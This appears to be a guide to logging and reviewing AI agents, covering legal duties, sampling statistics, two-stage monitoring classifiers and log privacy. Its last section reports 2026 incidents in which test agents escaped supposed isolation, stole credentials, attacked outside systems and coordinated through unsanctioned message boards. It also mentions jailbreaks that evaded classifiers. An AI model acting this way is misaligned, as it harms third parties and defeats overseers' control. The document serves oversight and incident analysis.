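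Annex III covers systems that filter applications or evaluate candidates, so the logging duty applies even when a recruiter makes the final decision. IMDA describes a recruiting agent at the software company Workday that would fall within Annex III because it reviews candidates, although it cannot make hiring decisions. The agent explains each recommendation, including the data it considered and the main factors. These explanations are worth keeping because the Act gives people affected by some high-risk decisions a right to an explanation.

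The vendor may not be able to supply everything the employer wants, because some of the information belongs to the company that makes the underlying model. The Act requires that company to give the vendor only a general description of the model, while the fuller technical documentation goes to the EU's AI Office and national authorities. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* argues that this leaves vendors legally responsible for systems they cannot fully document. The Act leaves some of the missing information to be covered by written agreements. A vendor that wants to log the exact model version behind every score should get the model company to agree to disclose the version before promising the employer that it will be logged.

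### Advice from Singapore and China

IMDA's framework is guidance for organisations that use agents for any purpose. It advises them to choose what to log based on their objectives, and suggests monitoring the exchanges between user and agent, the agent's tool calls, and the model's reasoning. Alerts can come from fixed thresholds, statistical methods that detect unusual behaviour, or other agents. The response should depend on the risk. If the shop followed this advice, it might pause the refund agent for human review after 20 refunds in a minute, but leave an odd meeting summary for a weekly check.

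IMDA advises giving priority to database updates and financial transactions. This would put the refund agent ahead of the CV screener, which only produces a score, whereas the AI Act puts the screener first. IMDA's wider list of risk factors narrows the difference, because it includes how much error the setting can tolerate.

In its *AI Safety and Governance Framework 2.0*, China's National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), a standards body, calls on operators of large-model services to keep logs of both system and user activity. The framework classifies systems by how critical the setting is, how capable the system is and how widely it is used, so it also covers more than a list of sensitive uses. A powerful coding agent would probably rank higher on these criteria than under the AI Act. China's national computer emergency response centre has also recommended a complete mechanism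 for auditing the logs of OpenClaw, the open-source agent.

Governments do not all require agent logs to be automatic, tamper-evident and complete enough to reconstruct an agent's decisions. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires automatic recording but does not mention tampering. Singapore's IMDA wants organisations to make it impossible to delete records of failures, but its monitoring advice gives no retention period. An organisation that uses agents in both the EU and Singapore could combine the Act's six-month minimum with IMDA's protection against deletion, subject to data-protection law.

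### Where the law and a risk ranking disagree

Suppose the company with six agents recruits in the EU. The table compares its ranking of the agents, first by tier and then by losses avoided per dollar, with the Act's logging duties.

| Deployment | Place in the company's ranking | Logging duty under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Sandboxed test agent | 1 | None |
| Refund agent | 2 | None |
| Coding agent | 3 | None |
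| Vendor-hosted CV screener | 4 | Yes, from December 2027 |
| Read-only support agent | 5 | None |
| Meeting summariser | 6 | None, unless the company uses it to evaluate staff |

Of the six deployments, only the CV screener has a clear logging duty, although it cannot change any records. The coding agent has the largest expected loss but no logging duty. *Agentic process evidence* notes that the Act's rules for high-risk systems do not automatically cover a development tool used to make another product.

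This difference is reasonable because the Act is meant to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights, and a rejected applicant cannot inspect the screener or choose another one. The company would bear much of the loss from a faulty coding agent, so it already has a motive to watch that agent. Coding agents still warrant attention because they can also damage other people's systems.

The law can apply indirectly to a coding agent, for example when the screener's vendor uses one to rewrite the scoring code and the new code amounts to a substantial modification. The recruitment checklist covers who initiated and approved such a change, when it took effect and which components it altered. The vendor could probably find these details in its code repository if a person reviewed the change, but might need the agent's own log if the agent made and released the change alone.

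A new use for an agent can also create legal duties. If a recruiter pastes 50 CVs into a general office assistant and asks it to rank them, that use falls under Annex III. Under Article 25, an organisation that changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk takes on the provider's duties. An inventory that lists only "office assistant" would miss this, so the owner should record what employees use the agent for. An agent that only books interviews probably falls outside the recruitment category, because it neither filters nor evaluates applicants.

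### Using the law as a floor

A company can use a risk ranking to justify logging more than the law requires, but not less. It should first identify the legal duties that apply to each deployment in its inventory, noting whether the company is the provider or the deployer and when each duty begins. It can then rank the deployments by risk and apply either the legal requirement or the one set by the ranking, whichever is stricter.

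The company should compare the legal requirements with its risk ranking separately for what the log contains, how long the company keeps it and who reviews it. For the CV screener, the law requires the company to keep logs for six months, which the ranking does not address. If the ranking calls for a person to read 20 screenings a week, the company needs to do that too, even though Article 12 does not require it. Data-protection law may also limit what the company can keep and for how long.

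The company should set aside money for its legal duties before it compares agents by the losses that logging would avoid. Suppose, using invented figures, that the records the law requires for the screener cost $12,000 a year and avoid no losses. Without this duty, the best use of a $100,000 budget was to log the coding agent and the refund agent in full, which avoided $130,000 in losses.

If the $12,000 has to come out of the same budget, the company can no longer afford both. Its best choice is then full logging for the test agent, the refund agent, the CV screener and the meeting summariser, which avoids $110,600 in losses. This leaves out the coding agent, although nothing about it has changed. Raising the budget by $12,000 would restore the original choice and avoid another $19,400 in losses, so the increase would be worthwhile.

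A company may be unsure whether the Act covers a particular agent, especially while the standards are unfinished. If so, it should log the agent as though the Act applies, because it could not recreate missing records later. If the Act turns out not to apply, the company will have spent money on some records it did not need.

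## How much to record and review above the minimum

Once an agent has the minimum log and meets any legal duty, its owner can record more detail, have people or programs review more of its sessions, or do both. Review helps the organisation find a session that went wrong, and detail helps an investigator who already knows which session to examine.

### Six steps of depth

The table adds detail to the kettle refund one step at a time.

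| Step | What it adds for the kettle refund | Question it newly answers |
|---|---|---|
| Action metadata | The refund tool ran at 09:14:11 and succeeded | What kind of action did the agent take, and when? |
| Tool arguments and results | Order 4471, £38, delivered 28 January 2026 | What exactly did it do, and what did the tools return? |
| Full prompts and outputs | The text of the help page, the customer's message and the reply | What information did the model have, and what did it tell the customer? |
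| Exposed reasoning | "The returns page allows 60 days" | What grounds did the model state before acting? |
| System state before and after | The whole order and customer record, before and after the run | What else changed, and how could someone put it back? |
| Live monitoring | An alert, before the payment, that the kettle arrived 41 days ago | Can anyone stop the action in time? |

The minimum log already covers the first two steps and contains references to the material in the third. Copying that material in full preserves text that nobody archived, such as a web page the agent visited once.

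Organisations need not take the steps in this order. For a coding agent, recording system state is probably more useful than recording reasoning. The refund tool changes one payment and one order status, so its arguments describe nearly everything it does. When a coding agent runs a script, however, the command might change hundreds of files without naming any of them. Comparing the folder before and after the run would show which files changed, and the company could restore them from the earlier copy.

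Live monitoring adds little to the record except alerts and people's responses to them. Its value comes from reading the record sooner, which matters most for irreversible actions.

### One product's logging levels

Celigo, whose software connects business applications, offers three logging levels for the AI agents its customers build. The default basic level records the agent's name, the time, the model, token counts, which tool ran and whether it succeeded. The detailed level adds the tools' inputs and outputs, the raw request to the model, its full response and a reasoning trace. Debug mode adds logs from hooks, the points where customers can run their own code.

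The basic level roughly matches the first step in the table, and the detailed level adds the next three together. A shop that wanted only the amount and order number of each refund might therefore have to store complete prompts too. Celigo also mentions a summary of each tool's input and output but does not list it under the basic level.

The basic record might still have helped in the kettle case, because it shows when an agent's search returned outdated content. If the shop had set an expiry date for its help pages, the log could have contained a warning next to the search that found the old page.

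Celigo advises customers to keep basic logging on at all times and switch on detailed logging only for deeper diagnosis. This works for a recurring fault, because the engineer can wait for it to happen again, but not for a single wrong refund discovered a month later. High-risk agents should therefore have detailed records from the start.

Celigo lets customers keep the logs for 7 to 180 days, with a default of 30. The longest setting is a few days short of the six months that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems, so a customer with that duty would have to export the logs. Celigo only lets customers export one run at a time.

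### Sampling the records or sampling the reviews

An organisation that cannot fully record and review every session can keep full records for only some sessions, or keep them for all sessions and review only some. The second option is safer because the organisation can still review more sessions later. If the shop keeps full records for a random 10% of conversations, it will have only the minimum log for about 90% of the customers who complain.

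Storage is cheap enough for most organisations to keep full records of every session and review only a sample. Keeping full records of only a sample makes more sense for a very large operation, or for content so sensitive that the organisation wants to hold as little of it as possible. Either way, the minimum log should cover every session. Otherwise the shop could not match its log against the payment service's list of refunds, since most refunds would have no log entry.

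The shop can review a random sample of sessions or only those with a warning sign, such as a large refund or a customer who asks for a manager. A reviewer will usually find more failures in an hour by reading the sessions with warning signs. But if the shop reviews only those sessions, it cannot estimate how often the agent fails overall, and it will miss any failure that produces no sign.

The harness can apply the same choice to records. It could hold the full content of every conversation for a week, then keep the conversations with a warning sign and a random 2% of the rest, and delete everything else. The weakness is that if the first sign of trouble is a complaint in the third week, the content will already have been deleted.

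### How many sessions to review

Suppose the shop reviews a randomly chosen share s of its sessions, and k sessions contain a failure. Each failed session goes unreviewed with probability 1 − s, so all k go unreviewed with probability (1 − s)^k. The chance of reviewing at least one failure is therefore 1 − (1 − s)^k.

| Failed sessions (k) | Chance of reviewing at least one, at s = 1% | At s = 10% | Share needed for a 95% chance |
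|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 95% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% | 26% |
| 100 | 63% | over 99.9% | 3% |

In the earlier invented example, the refund agent handled 10,000 conversations a month and made about 100 wrong refunds. Reviewing 3% of the conversations would take ten hours at two minutes each and would almost certainly include at least one wrong refund. If the agent leaked the customer database in one conversation, the same review would have only a 3% chance of including that conversation.

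The formula assumes that the reviewer recognises every failure in the sample. If they recognise a failure only half the time, the chance of finding at least one of ten failures in a 10% sample falls from 65% to 40%. A reviewer who sees only action metadata would never recognise the kettle refund as a mistake, however many sessions they read. Recording more detail about each session can therefore help more than reviewing more sessions.

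It also assumes that each failed session has an independent chance of selection. Suppose the shop picks one day a month at random and reviews every conversation from that day, about 3% of the total. If ten failures were spread randomly over the month, the shop would have a 29% chance of reviewing at least one. If a bad software update caused all ten on one afternoon, the chance would be 3%.

When a sample contains no failures, the true failure rate can still be higher than people tend to expect. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives a simple rule for surgeons who have never seen a particular complication. If none of n patients had it, and n is above 30, the upper limit on its rate at 95% confidence is about 3/n. The 3 comes from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for the rate p.

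If the shop reviews 1,000 random conversations and finds no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%. At 10,000 conversations a month, that would mean 30 wrong refunds, costing £1,140. If the reviewer recognises only half of all failures, that upper limit doubles to 0.6%. The result applies only to the agent that was sampled, so a new model would require a new sample.

Lower limits soon require more review than the shop can do. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the shop would need about 30,000 clean sessions, or 1,000 hours of review. For the one-in-a-million leak, it would need three million sessions and 100,000 hours. Random review measures common failures well, but for rare and severe ones the shop has to rely on restrictions or on a program that checks every session.

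### What network operators lost by sampling

Srikumar and Nguyen cite NetFlow as a precedent for recording less. NetFlow is a Cisco router feature that summarises each flow, a one-way stream of packets between the same addresses and ports. Even these summaries can burden a router. *Towards Informative Statistical Flow Inversion* (2007) cites an analysis in which flow records took up to 68% of one router's processing power.

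Operators therefore have the router sample packets. Cisco's *Using NetFlow Filtering or Sampling to Select the Network Traffic to Track* (2012) explains that the router can process one randomly chosen packet out of every n. An older method took every nth packet, but this can give inaccurate statistics when traffic arrives in a fixed pattern. Logging every hundredth agent session would have the same problem if, for example, a scheduled job also started every hundredth session.

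Operators can also sample high-priority traffic more heavily, which closely resembles logging by risk. Cloudflare's *Recommended sampling rate* gives 1 packet in 100 as an example of frequent sampling and suggests rates such as 1 in 4,000 for networks with more traffic.

Sampling can reduce data volume by less than the sampling rate suggests. Cisco estimates that sampling 1 packet in 100 cuts the exported data by only about half, probably because a flow with thousands of packets still gets a record once the router has sampled one of them.

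The losses fall mainly on short flows. *Revisiting the Issues On Netflow Sample and Export Performance* (2007) found that packet sampling either missed short flows or reduced them to a single packet, and that single-packet flows made up more than 90% of the sampled data. *Is Sampled Data Sufficient for Anomaly Detection?* (Mai, Chuah and colleagues, 2006) tested whether sampling affects attack detection. The researchers applied four sampling methods to traffic from a large internet provider, then ran three attack-detection programs on it, one for sudden surges in traffic and two for port scans, in which an attacker probes many addresses or ports.

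All four methods made the programs less accurate. Sampling individual packets reduced accuracy the most, and sampling whole flows reduced it the least. Two methods designed to measure the largest flows accurately did poorly because they missed small flows, which are often the source of attacks. An organisation that kept full records of only its longest or most expensive agent sessions would similarly miss short, cheap ones such as the kettle refund.

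Agent logs should therefore sample whole runs rather than single calls. The kettle conversation had five calls, three to the model and two to tools. If the shop kept a random 10% of the calls from 100,000 such conversations, it would expect to have one complete conversation, compared with 10,000 if it kept 10% of the conversations. Mai and colleagues note that sampling whole flows demands a lot from a router, but a harness already tracks which run each call belongs to.

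A NetFlow record contains metadata but no packet content, and *Survey on Incremental Approaches for Network Anomaly Detection* (2012) points out that this makes some attacks impossible to find. Similarly, an agent log that contained only tool names and times would not show hidden instructions in a web page.

Sampling network packets is a good precedent for estimating overall patterns with little overhead. It is a much weaker precedent for sampling payment records, because a shop may have to account for any refund, while network operators rarely need to account for a particular packet.

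### A cheap check before an expensive one

A program can examine every session if most of them get only a cheap check. In two-stage checking, the first stage checks every session and passes suspicious ones to a slower, more accurate second stage. If the first stage costs c₁ per session, the second costs c₂, and the first passes on a share e of sessions, the average cost per session is c₁ + e × c₂.

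Anthropic used this method to reduce the cost of its constitutional classifiers, programs that block attempts to get help from its Claude models with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* that the first version added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe three later designs in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They had people try to find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards, and counted the serious ones.

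| Design | Computing cost, relative to the previous generation | Serious jailbreaks found per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 0.019 |
| One classifier that reads both sides of the exchange | 150% | 0.009 |
| Two stages, both separate classifiers | 27.8% | 0.009 |
| Two stages, with a probe first | 3.5% | 0.005 |

In the first two-stage design, the first classifier cost about a third as much to run as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. The average cost was therefore 0.33 + 0.10, or 43% of the cost of running the second classifier on everything. The first stage accounted for 77% of that cost, so making it cheaper would save the most.

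The final design replaced the first classifier with a probe, a small calculation on numbers the model already produces while it writes, which adds almost no computation. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe passed on about 5.5% of exchanges, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal. The second stage therefore cleared about 99% of the exchanges the probe passed on. The first stage can raise this many false alarms because it only sends exchanges for a second check.

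Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that the system would add about 1% to compute if applied to Claude Opus 4.0's traffic, though the trial ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The estimate is plausible, since 3.5% of 23.7% is about 0.8%. Two-stage checking does not account for all of the savings, because a newer second-stage classifier on its own cut compute to a third of what the single classifier used. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the two-stage approach to a 2001 method for detecting objects in images, and cites other work in which a probe backed by a language model achieved most of the language model's accuracy with little more compute than the probe alone.

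Most companies cannot copy the cheapest part, because a company that rents a model usually has no access to the model's internal numbers. The classifiers also look for a narrow kind of content and were trained on a large set of examples. A bank would find it harder to train a classifier to recognise a discriminatory decision about a client.

A simple rule can be the first stage instead. For example, the refund agent's harness could flag every refund requested more than 30 days after delivery. This check would take almost no compute and would have caught the kettle refund. The second stage could be a model that compares the whole conversation with the current returns policy.

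The second stage needs enough material to judge the case. Attackers fooled the older classifiers by having the model call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", which looked harmless to a classifier that read only the answer. The design that read both sides of the conversation let through fewer than half as many serious jailbreaks per attempt, but testers found only two such jailbreaks against it, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Similarly, the refund agent's reply "your refund is within the 60-day window" would look fine to a checker that couldn't see the policy.

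Reviewers never see the failures that the first stage misses, so the organisation should also review a random sample of unflagged sessions. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rule flags 2,000 of 100,000 sessions, and reviewers read all of these and find 300 failures. They then read 1,000 random sessions from the other 98,000 and find 5 failures, which suggests about 490 failures among the unflagged sessions. The rule therefore caught about 38% of the estimated 790 failures.

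Reviewing all 3,000 sessions would take 100 hours. The estimate of 490 is rough, since 5 failures in 1,000 sessions are consistent with anywhere from about 160 to 1,140 failures in the other 98,000. Even so, the shop would know that its rule misses many failures. Without the random sample, it would have seen only the 300 that the rule caught.

If the shop samples some sessions more heavily than others, it has to divide the number of errors found in each group by that group's sampling rate to estimate the total. For example, if reviewers find 4 wrong refunds in a 20% sample of large refunds and 3 in a 1% sample of small ones, the estimated totals are 20 wrong large refunds and 300 wrong small ones. Comparing only the raw counts would make large refunds look like the bigger problem.

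### What reviewers face when they audit an agent

Even a simple task can leave a long record. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a study for the research institute Data & Society, describes a system of five agents that had to answer a trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The answer was two or three words long, but the agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words. At 250 words a minute, a reviewer would need about 29 minutes to read them.

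Passi and Singh took this example from another study. Their own evidence comes from a computational biology laboratory where researchers test how well agents do ordinary lab work. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It was supposed to calculate an average for each fly, then average those across the group. Its final numbers were within the accepted range, so it would have passed a check of its output.

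The researchers checked the agent's work and found that it had used one fly to represent all of them. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer was right by luck, and the same method could fail on the next set of flies. To find this problem, a reviewer needs the code the agent ran, which is the second step of depth. Neither the final output nor a message confirming that the code ran without errors would reveal it.

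Another task was to label when a fly's leg was on the ground. The researchers found that an agent could shift every label by one video frame when moving data between two programming languages, because one counts from zero and the other from one. The code would still run and the graph would look plausible. Even with the complete record, a reviewer could miss the error unless they knew to look for it.

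The lead researcher on the project checked a graph of the fly's left and right front legs rather than trying to read everything. The legs should move in opposite directions as the fly walks, so if they did not, something had gone wrong earlier in the analysis. Passi and Singh recommend designing monitoring around cues like this one, chosen by people who understand the work. For the refund agent, a useful display would put the delivery date, the date of the help page and the amount side by side, which a reviewer could reasonably check in two minutes.

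Live review is even harder, because the agent may change its plan while the reviewer is reading. Passi and Singh also warn that reviewers can become complacent when an agent is usually right. A company could test for complacency by occasionally adding a fake, incorrect refund to the reviewers' queue.

The study shows that an organisation can have a complete log and still lack anyone able to interpret it. It covers few cases, in a field with unusually strict rules about method, so it cannot show how often agents get the right answer in the wrong way. Passi and Singh conclude that organisations should give reviewers time, training and the authority to stop an agent, and should make access to a vendor's logs a condition of using its agents.

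### How a fuller log can do harm

Each increase in logging depth copies more of what the agent has read into the log. Lee (2026), in *Securing AI Agents*, describes a support agent that opens a customer's record to answer a billing question. An old notes field in that record contains a full credit card number. The agent never uses the number, but the log now includes it, and anyone who can search the log can find it.

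Passwords in logs can do more damage than personal data. If a coding agent reads a configuration file, the full tool result may contain the password to a production database. An engineer with access to the logs could then get into a database the company never meant them to see. An attacker could also cause such a leak deliberately. Lee points out that hidden instructions may get a model to reveal a secret, and that logging the response exposes the secret even if nobody else receives the response.

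Trade secrets leak in a similar way. A meeting summariser with full logging keeps a transcript of every board meeting it covers. If an outside company stores the logs, its servers also hold the board's discussion of an unannounced takeover.

Agent logs also record the people who use the agents. An engineer's prompts to a coding agent show when they started work, what they didn't understand and how often they asked for help. The company may have collected the prompts to investigate software failures, but a manager could use them to decide whom to dismiss. Employees who expect this may stop asking the agent honest questions or switch to tools that the company cannot log.

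Finally, a court may order a company to hand over its logs in a lawsuit. The logs can help the company if they show that it acted properly. But reasoning text can contain speculation that the agent never acted on, such as a guess that an applicant is pregnant, and the applicant's lawyer would quote it. Deleting logs on a regular schedule reduces this risk, but a company that expects a lawsuit must generally keep the relevant records and can be penalised for deleting them.

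This is a reason to require a specific purpose before adding each step beyond the minimum log. It does not justify leaving out the minimum log itself, which can mostly refer to sensitive text without copying it.

### Protecting the log, and what it costs an investigator

The safest way to protect data is not to collect it. Lee recommends recording identifiers, classifications, decisions and times by default, and leaving out prompts and documents. This works only if the remaining fields still let an investigator find the evidence. Lee claims that his sample record of an agent retrieving a document is enough to reconstruct what happened. It includes the tool's name, the user's role, the document's classification as "internal" and the fact that a filter masked personal data, but no identifier for the document. If the refund agent produced such a record, the investigator would know that it had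 read an internal document but not which one.

Redaction at capture removes sensitive values before the log reaches storage. Lee suggests combining fixed patterns, which suit card numbers, with word lists and models that recognise names and addresses. His examples use one vendor's product, but other products can do the same. The investigator loses whatever the software removes, and the software makes mistakes. For example, a pattern that masks every long number might also remove order numbers.

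Replacing each value with a consistent code loses less information than blanking it out. If customer C-3302 always appears under the same code, an investigator can see that one person received nine refunds without learning who they are. Some questions need the original value. An investigator who suspects that a CV screener marks down foreign-sounding names cannot check this in a log without names, so the company would need to keep the original CVs elsewhere.

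Storing content separately from metadata lets the company protect each differently. The log keeps a reference to each prompt, and the prompt is kept in a second store with stricter access and earlier deletion. Most reviews don't require access to the second store. An investigator who needs a prompt has to make an extra request, and sometimes the prompt has already been deleted.

Access limits mainly slow an investigator down. At Celigo, an owner or administrator must first allow the storage of sensitive content for a whole environment, and the audit log records that decision. After that, anyone with permission to manage a workflow can switch on detailed logging for it and read the results. The same people can delete the stored logs, so whoever built a faulty agent could erase the evidence. A company would do better to give deletion rights to someone who doesn't build agents. It could also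 require a second person's approval to open sensitive content, except in emergencies when an hour's delay would let the damage spread.

Retention by tier sets a different deletion date for each kind of record. Lee suggests short periods for debugging logs and longer ones for quality statistics and audit events. If the shop deleted prompts after 30 days and kept the minimum log for a year, an investigator looking into a complaint on day 45 would have the amount and the name of the help page, but not the customer's exact words. The shop can reduce this loss by saving the full content as soon as someone complains or a check flags the session. It should also save a random sample, or its older records will consist mostly of problem cases.

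Srikumar and Nguyen argue that companies should build these protections into the log's format from the start. Doing so also saves work, since a company that stores prompts and metadata together for a year will have to separate them before it can delete either one alone.

The six-agent company might aim for the following settings, all of them invented.

| Deployment | Detail above the minimum | Review each month | Content kept for |
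|---|---|---|---|
| Refund agent | Full prompts and outputs | All flagged refunds; 300 random conversations | 120 days |
| Coding agent | Commands, outputs, and files before and after | All flagged runs; 50 random runs | 90 days |
| Vendor-hosted CV screener | Extracted profile for every applicant | All complaints; 80 random screenings | One year |
| Sandboxed test agent | System state; live alerts for outside connections | Every alert; 10 random runs | 90 days |
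| Read-only support agent | Full prompts and outputs for a random 10% | 100 random conversations | 30 days |
| Meeting summariser | None | 5 random summaries | No extra content |

The company keeps the refund agent's logged content for 120 days so that it is still available when the quarterly accounts show a loss. It keeps the CV screener's content longer because rejected applicants may take months to complain. The support agent cannot change any records, so the company accepts that it will usually have to investigate a wrong answer without the full prompt. The summariser's owner keeps even less detail because a full log of private meetings would probably be more dangerous than a bad summary.

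## What the agent incidents of 2026 show about ranking and records

Logging the riskiest agents first makes sense only if organisations can tell in advance which agents are dangerous. The case is stronger if good records also help people discover failures sooner. Several incidents in 2026, most of them at AI companies, test both assumptions.

### What happened and who noticed

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software weaknesses, in an environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate from the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, between 11 and 13 July the agents obtained credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories to try to do better on the test. Most of the activity came from a model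 that OpenAI had built for internal research and did not intend to release.

Anthropic then checked its own tests, and its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models got into the real systems of outside organisations during hacking exercises. The instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner that supplied the exercises. In the most serious case, the model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data.

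The table lists the Hugging Face break-in twice because Hugging Face and OpenAI detected it separately. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) came five days before OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were involved. The first row covers earlier behaviour, in which agents inside OpenAI began leaving each other messages on a shared internal server without permission. OpenAI first disclosed this behaviour at a security conference, according to Fortune (2026).

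| Incident | Happened | Detected | Disclosed | Records used to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message boards inside OpenAI | From 12 May | Around 26 May, by an internal team; again after an alert on 27 June | 5 August | Not stated for May; a security tool's alert in June |
| Hugging Face break-in, as Hugging Face saw it | 11–13 July | Week of 13 July; day not stated | 16 July | Security records from its own systems |
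| Hugging Face break-in, as OpenAI saw it | 11–13 July | Alert on 19 July; link to Hugging Face found on 20 July | 21 July | Alert about unusual account activity; files the agents had stored elsewhere |
| Anthropic's three breaches | Earliest in April; other dates not stated | 24 July | 30 July | Transcripts of test runs |

Hugging Face noticed the break-in first. Its disclosure gives no exact day, but *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July. On 17 July, OpenAI still did not know that its own agents were responsible, and it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

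OpenAI discovered the attack on Hugging Face while investigating a different one. By 19 July, agents were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, which triggered an alert. Responders then searched an outside account that the agents had used for storage and found Hugging Face credentials in it. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response. The companies could connect their investigations because the same credentials appeared in both sets of records.

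In another case, OpenAI did not learn until August about access to an Australian Medicare portal in June. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that independent researchers had found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on DseWiki, a largely dormant German programming wiki. The researchers said OpenAI's agents had used the wiki as a message board for about two months.

### Where a ranking would have put these tests

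Neither company has published a risk ranking from before the incidents, but the common factor lists can be applied to the tests. Both companies believed that the agents could not reach outside systems. If that had been true, the tests would have looked low-risk on IMDA's factors for sensitive data and external systems, and the agents' actions would have counted as reversible under the Partnership on AI's list because they took place in a sandbox. Anthropic acknowledges that an exercise with only fictional targets "may appear to be low-risk".

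But the agents' abilities were a reason to rank them higher. OpenAI's test environment could give an agent a command line, a programming language and a way to install software, and the agents chose their own steps over long runs. The fixed rules in the ranking example would have put them in the top tier, along with the invented company's test agent. A ranking by expected loss would probably have put them lower, because both companies would have underestimated the chance that the sandbox would fail.

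Because both companies believed the tests were isolated, they were willing to run the models without some of the safeguards that customers' versions have, in order to measure what the models could do at their best. Suppose, with invented figures, that a sandbox fails in one run in 10,000 and the usual safeguards miss one in ten of the resulting attacks. The chance of harm is then one in 100,000 per run. Without the safeguards, it is one in 10,000, and if the sandbox was never closed, the only remaining protection is the agent's own restraint. An organisation should therefore rank a test by the safeguards that are running, and check the isolation before counting it as one of them.

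OpenAI had also chosen what to monitor first. Its programs that read models' reasoning for signs of misconduct had mainly covered internal coding agents rather than research workloads. It now aims to cover every workload in which a model has tools. OpenAI says its present system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but OpenAI made the estimate after it knew what to look for, and it does not say how many false alarms the system raises.

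The risk was easier to see by late May. On 26 May, agents reached the internet in ways OpenAI had not allowed, and an internal team noticed around then. IMDA lists odd behaviour among the events that should trigger a review. If OpenAI had moved its research agents to the top tier then, it would have had 46 days to improve their monitoring before the break-in at Hugging Face.

### Agents with tasks they could not finish

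In many of the runs that went wrong, the agent could not complete its task by the intended route, a condition that neither factor list includes. The first message on the board in OpenAI's timeline came from an agent that needed a file it could not get. In two of Anthropic's three cases, the model looked elsewhere after failing to reach its intended target.

In ExploitGym, the problem was concentrated in tasks that no model had ever solved. OpenAI found that these were 198 of the test's 898 tasks, or 22%, but made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer they worked. Anyone choosing which transcripts to read could have started with long runs on tasks that no model had solved.

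OpenAI reported this pattern after the event, and it may not hold for other agents. But an organisation can check for it with little extra work, because the minimum log already includes failed tool calls. If the shop's order look-up stopped working, its refund agent might start guessing order numbers or searching other databases for the customer's details. A program could flag any run with, say, five failed calls in a row, and someone could read what the agent did next.

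### How much the records helped

Anthropic had kept transcripts of its tests, but at least 12 weeks passed between the earliest breaches and their discovery. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to begin a review on 23 July. Reviewers found suspicious transcripts the same day and had identified all three incidents by the next. Having complete records made the search quick, but keeping them had not led anyone to start it.

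Reading a random sample of runs would probably not have revealed the breaches sooner. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet, and only six were involved in the breaches. A 1% sample would have had a 6% chance of including at least one of those six, and a 10% sample would have had a 47% chance. A program that checked every run for outside connections would have done far better, since none of these tests was supposed to make them. Anthropic says that monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

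The victims' own records did not help in these cases. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations before publishing its account, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

OpenAI received warnings before the break-in at Hugging Face. After the alert on 27 June, responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found the message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. After a second alert on 5 July, they discovered that agents had taken administrator control of the server behind the board. OpenAI took the server offline, made some repairs and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The break-in began four days later. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood how significant the message board was. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company failed to act on several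 warning signs.

More detailed logs might have helped the staff judge the danger in June, but they already knew that agents were communicating outside the test's rules. They also needed a rule that such communication was enough to stop a run. OpenAI has since adopted a similar rule, under which teams that receive a severe alert are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

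Even a correct response can take too long. On 19 July, the alert came at 12:03 UTC, but responders did not begin stopping the test until 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 entries from the service where OpenAI keeps passwords and keys.

An organisation should log its own response as well, including who saw each alert and what they decided. In August, state attorneys general (2026) asked OpenAI for all its material on how it discovered the intrusion.

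Hugging Face provides the best evidence that records can speed up discovery. It used a language model to sort through its security records, and the combination of several signals exposed the break-in. Other models then analysed more than 17,000 logged events, which Hugging Face says took hours instead of the usual days. It detected the attack without needing the agents' reasoning, but on 16 July it still did not know which model was behind it.

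The commercial models that Hugging Face's analysts tried first refused to process the logs because the logs contained real attack commands. The analysts had to switch to an open-weight model, which anyone can download, and run it on the company's own servers. An organisation that plans to have a model read its logs should test the model on logs from a sample attack beforehand.

### Reconstructing what 1,200 agents did

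Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices with more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording the actions and reasoning of one agent. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

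To learn how the agents divided the work, the investigators had to match each message to the agents that wrote and read it, because the transcript of a single run could not have shown this. They found one agent that had sent hundreds of assignments to others. In a random sample of 30 runs, 9 had received work that originated with that agent, sometimes through intermediaries. In an ordinary company, the identifier of the calling run would link each run to the one that assigned its work, but these agents were never supposed to call one another.

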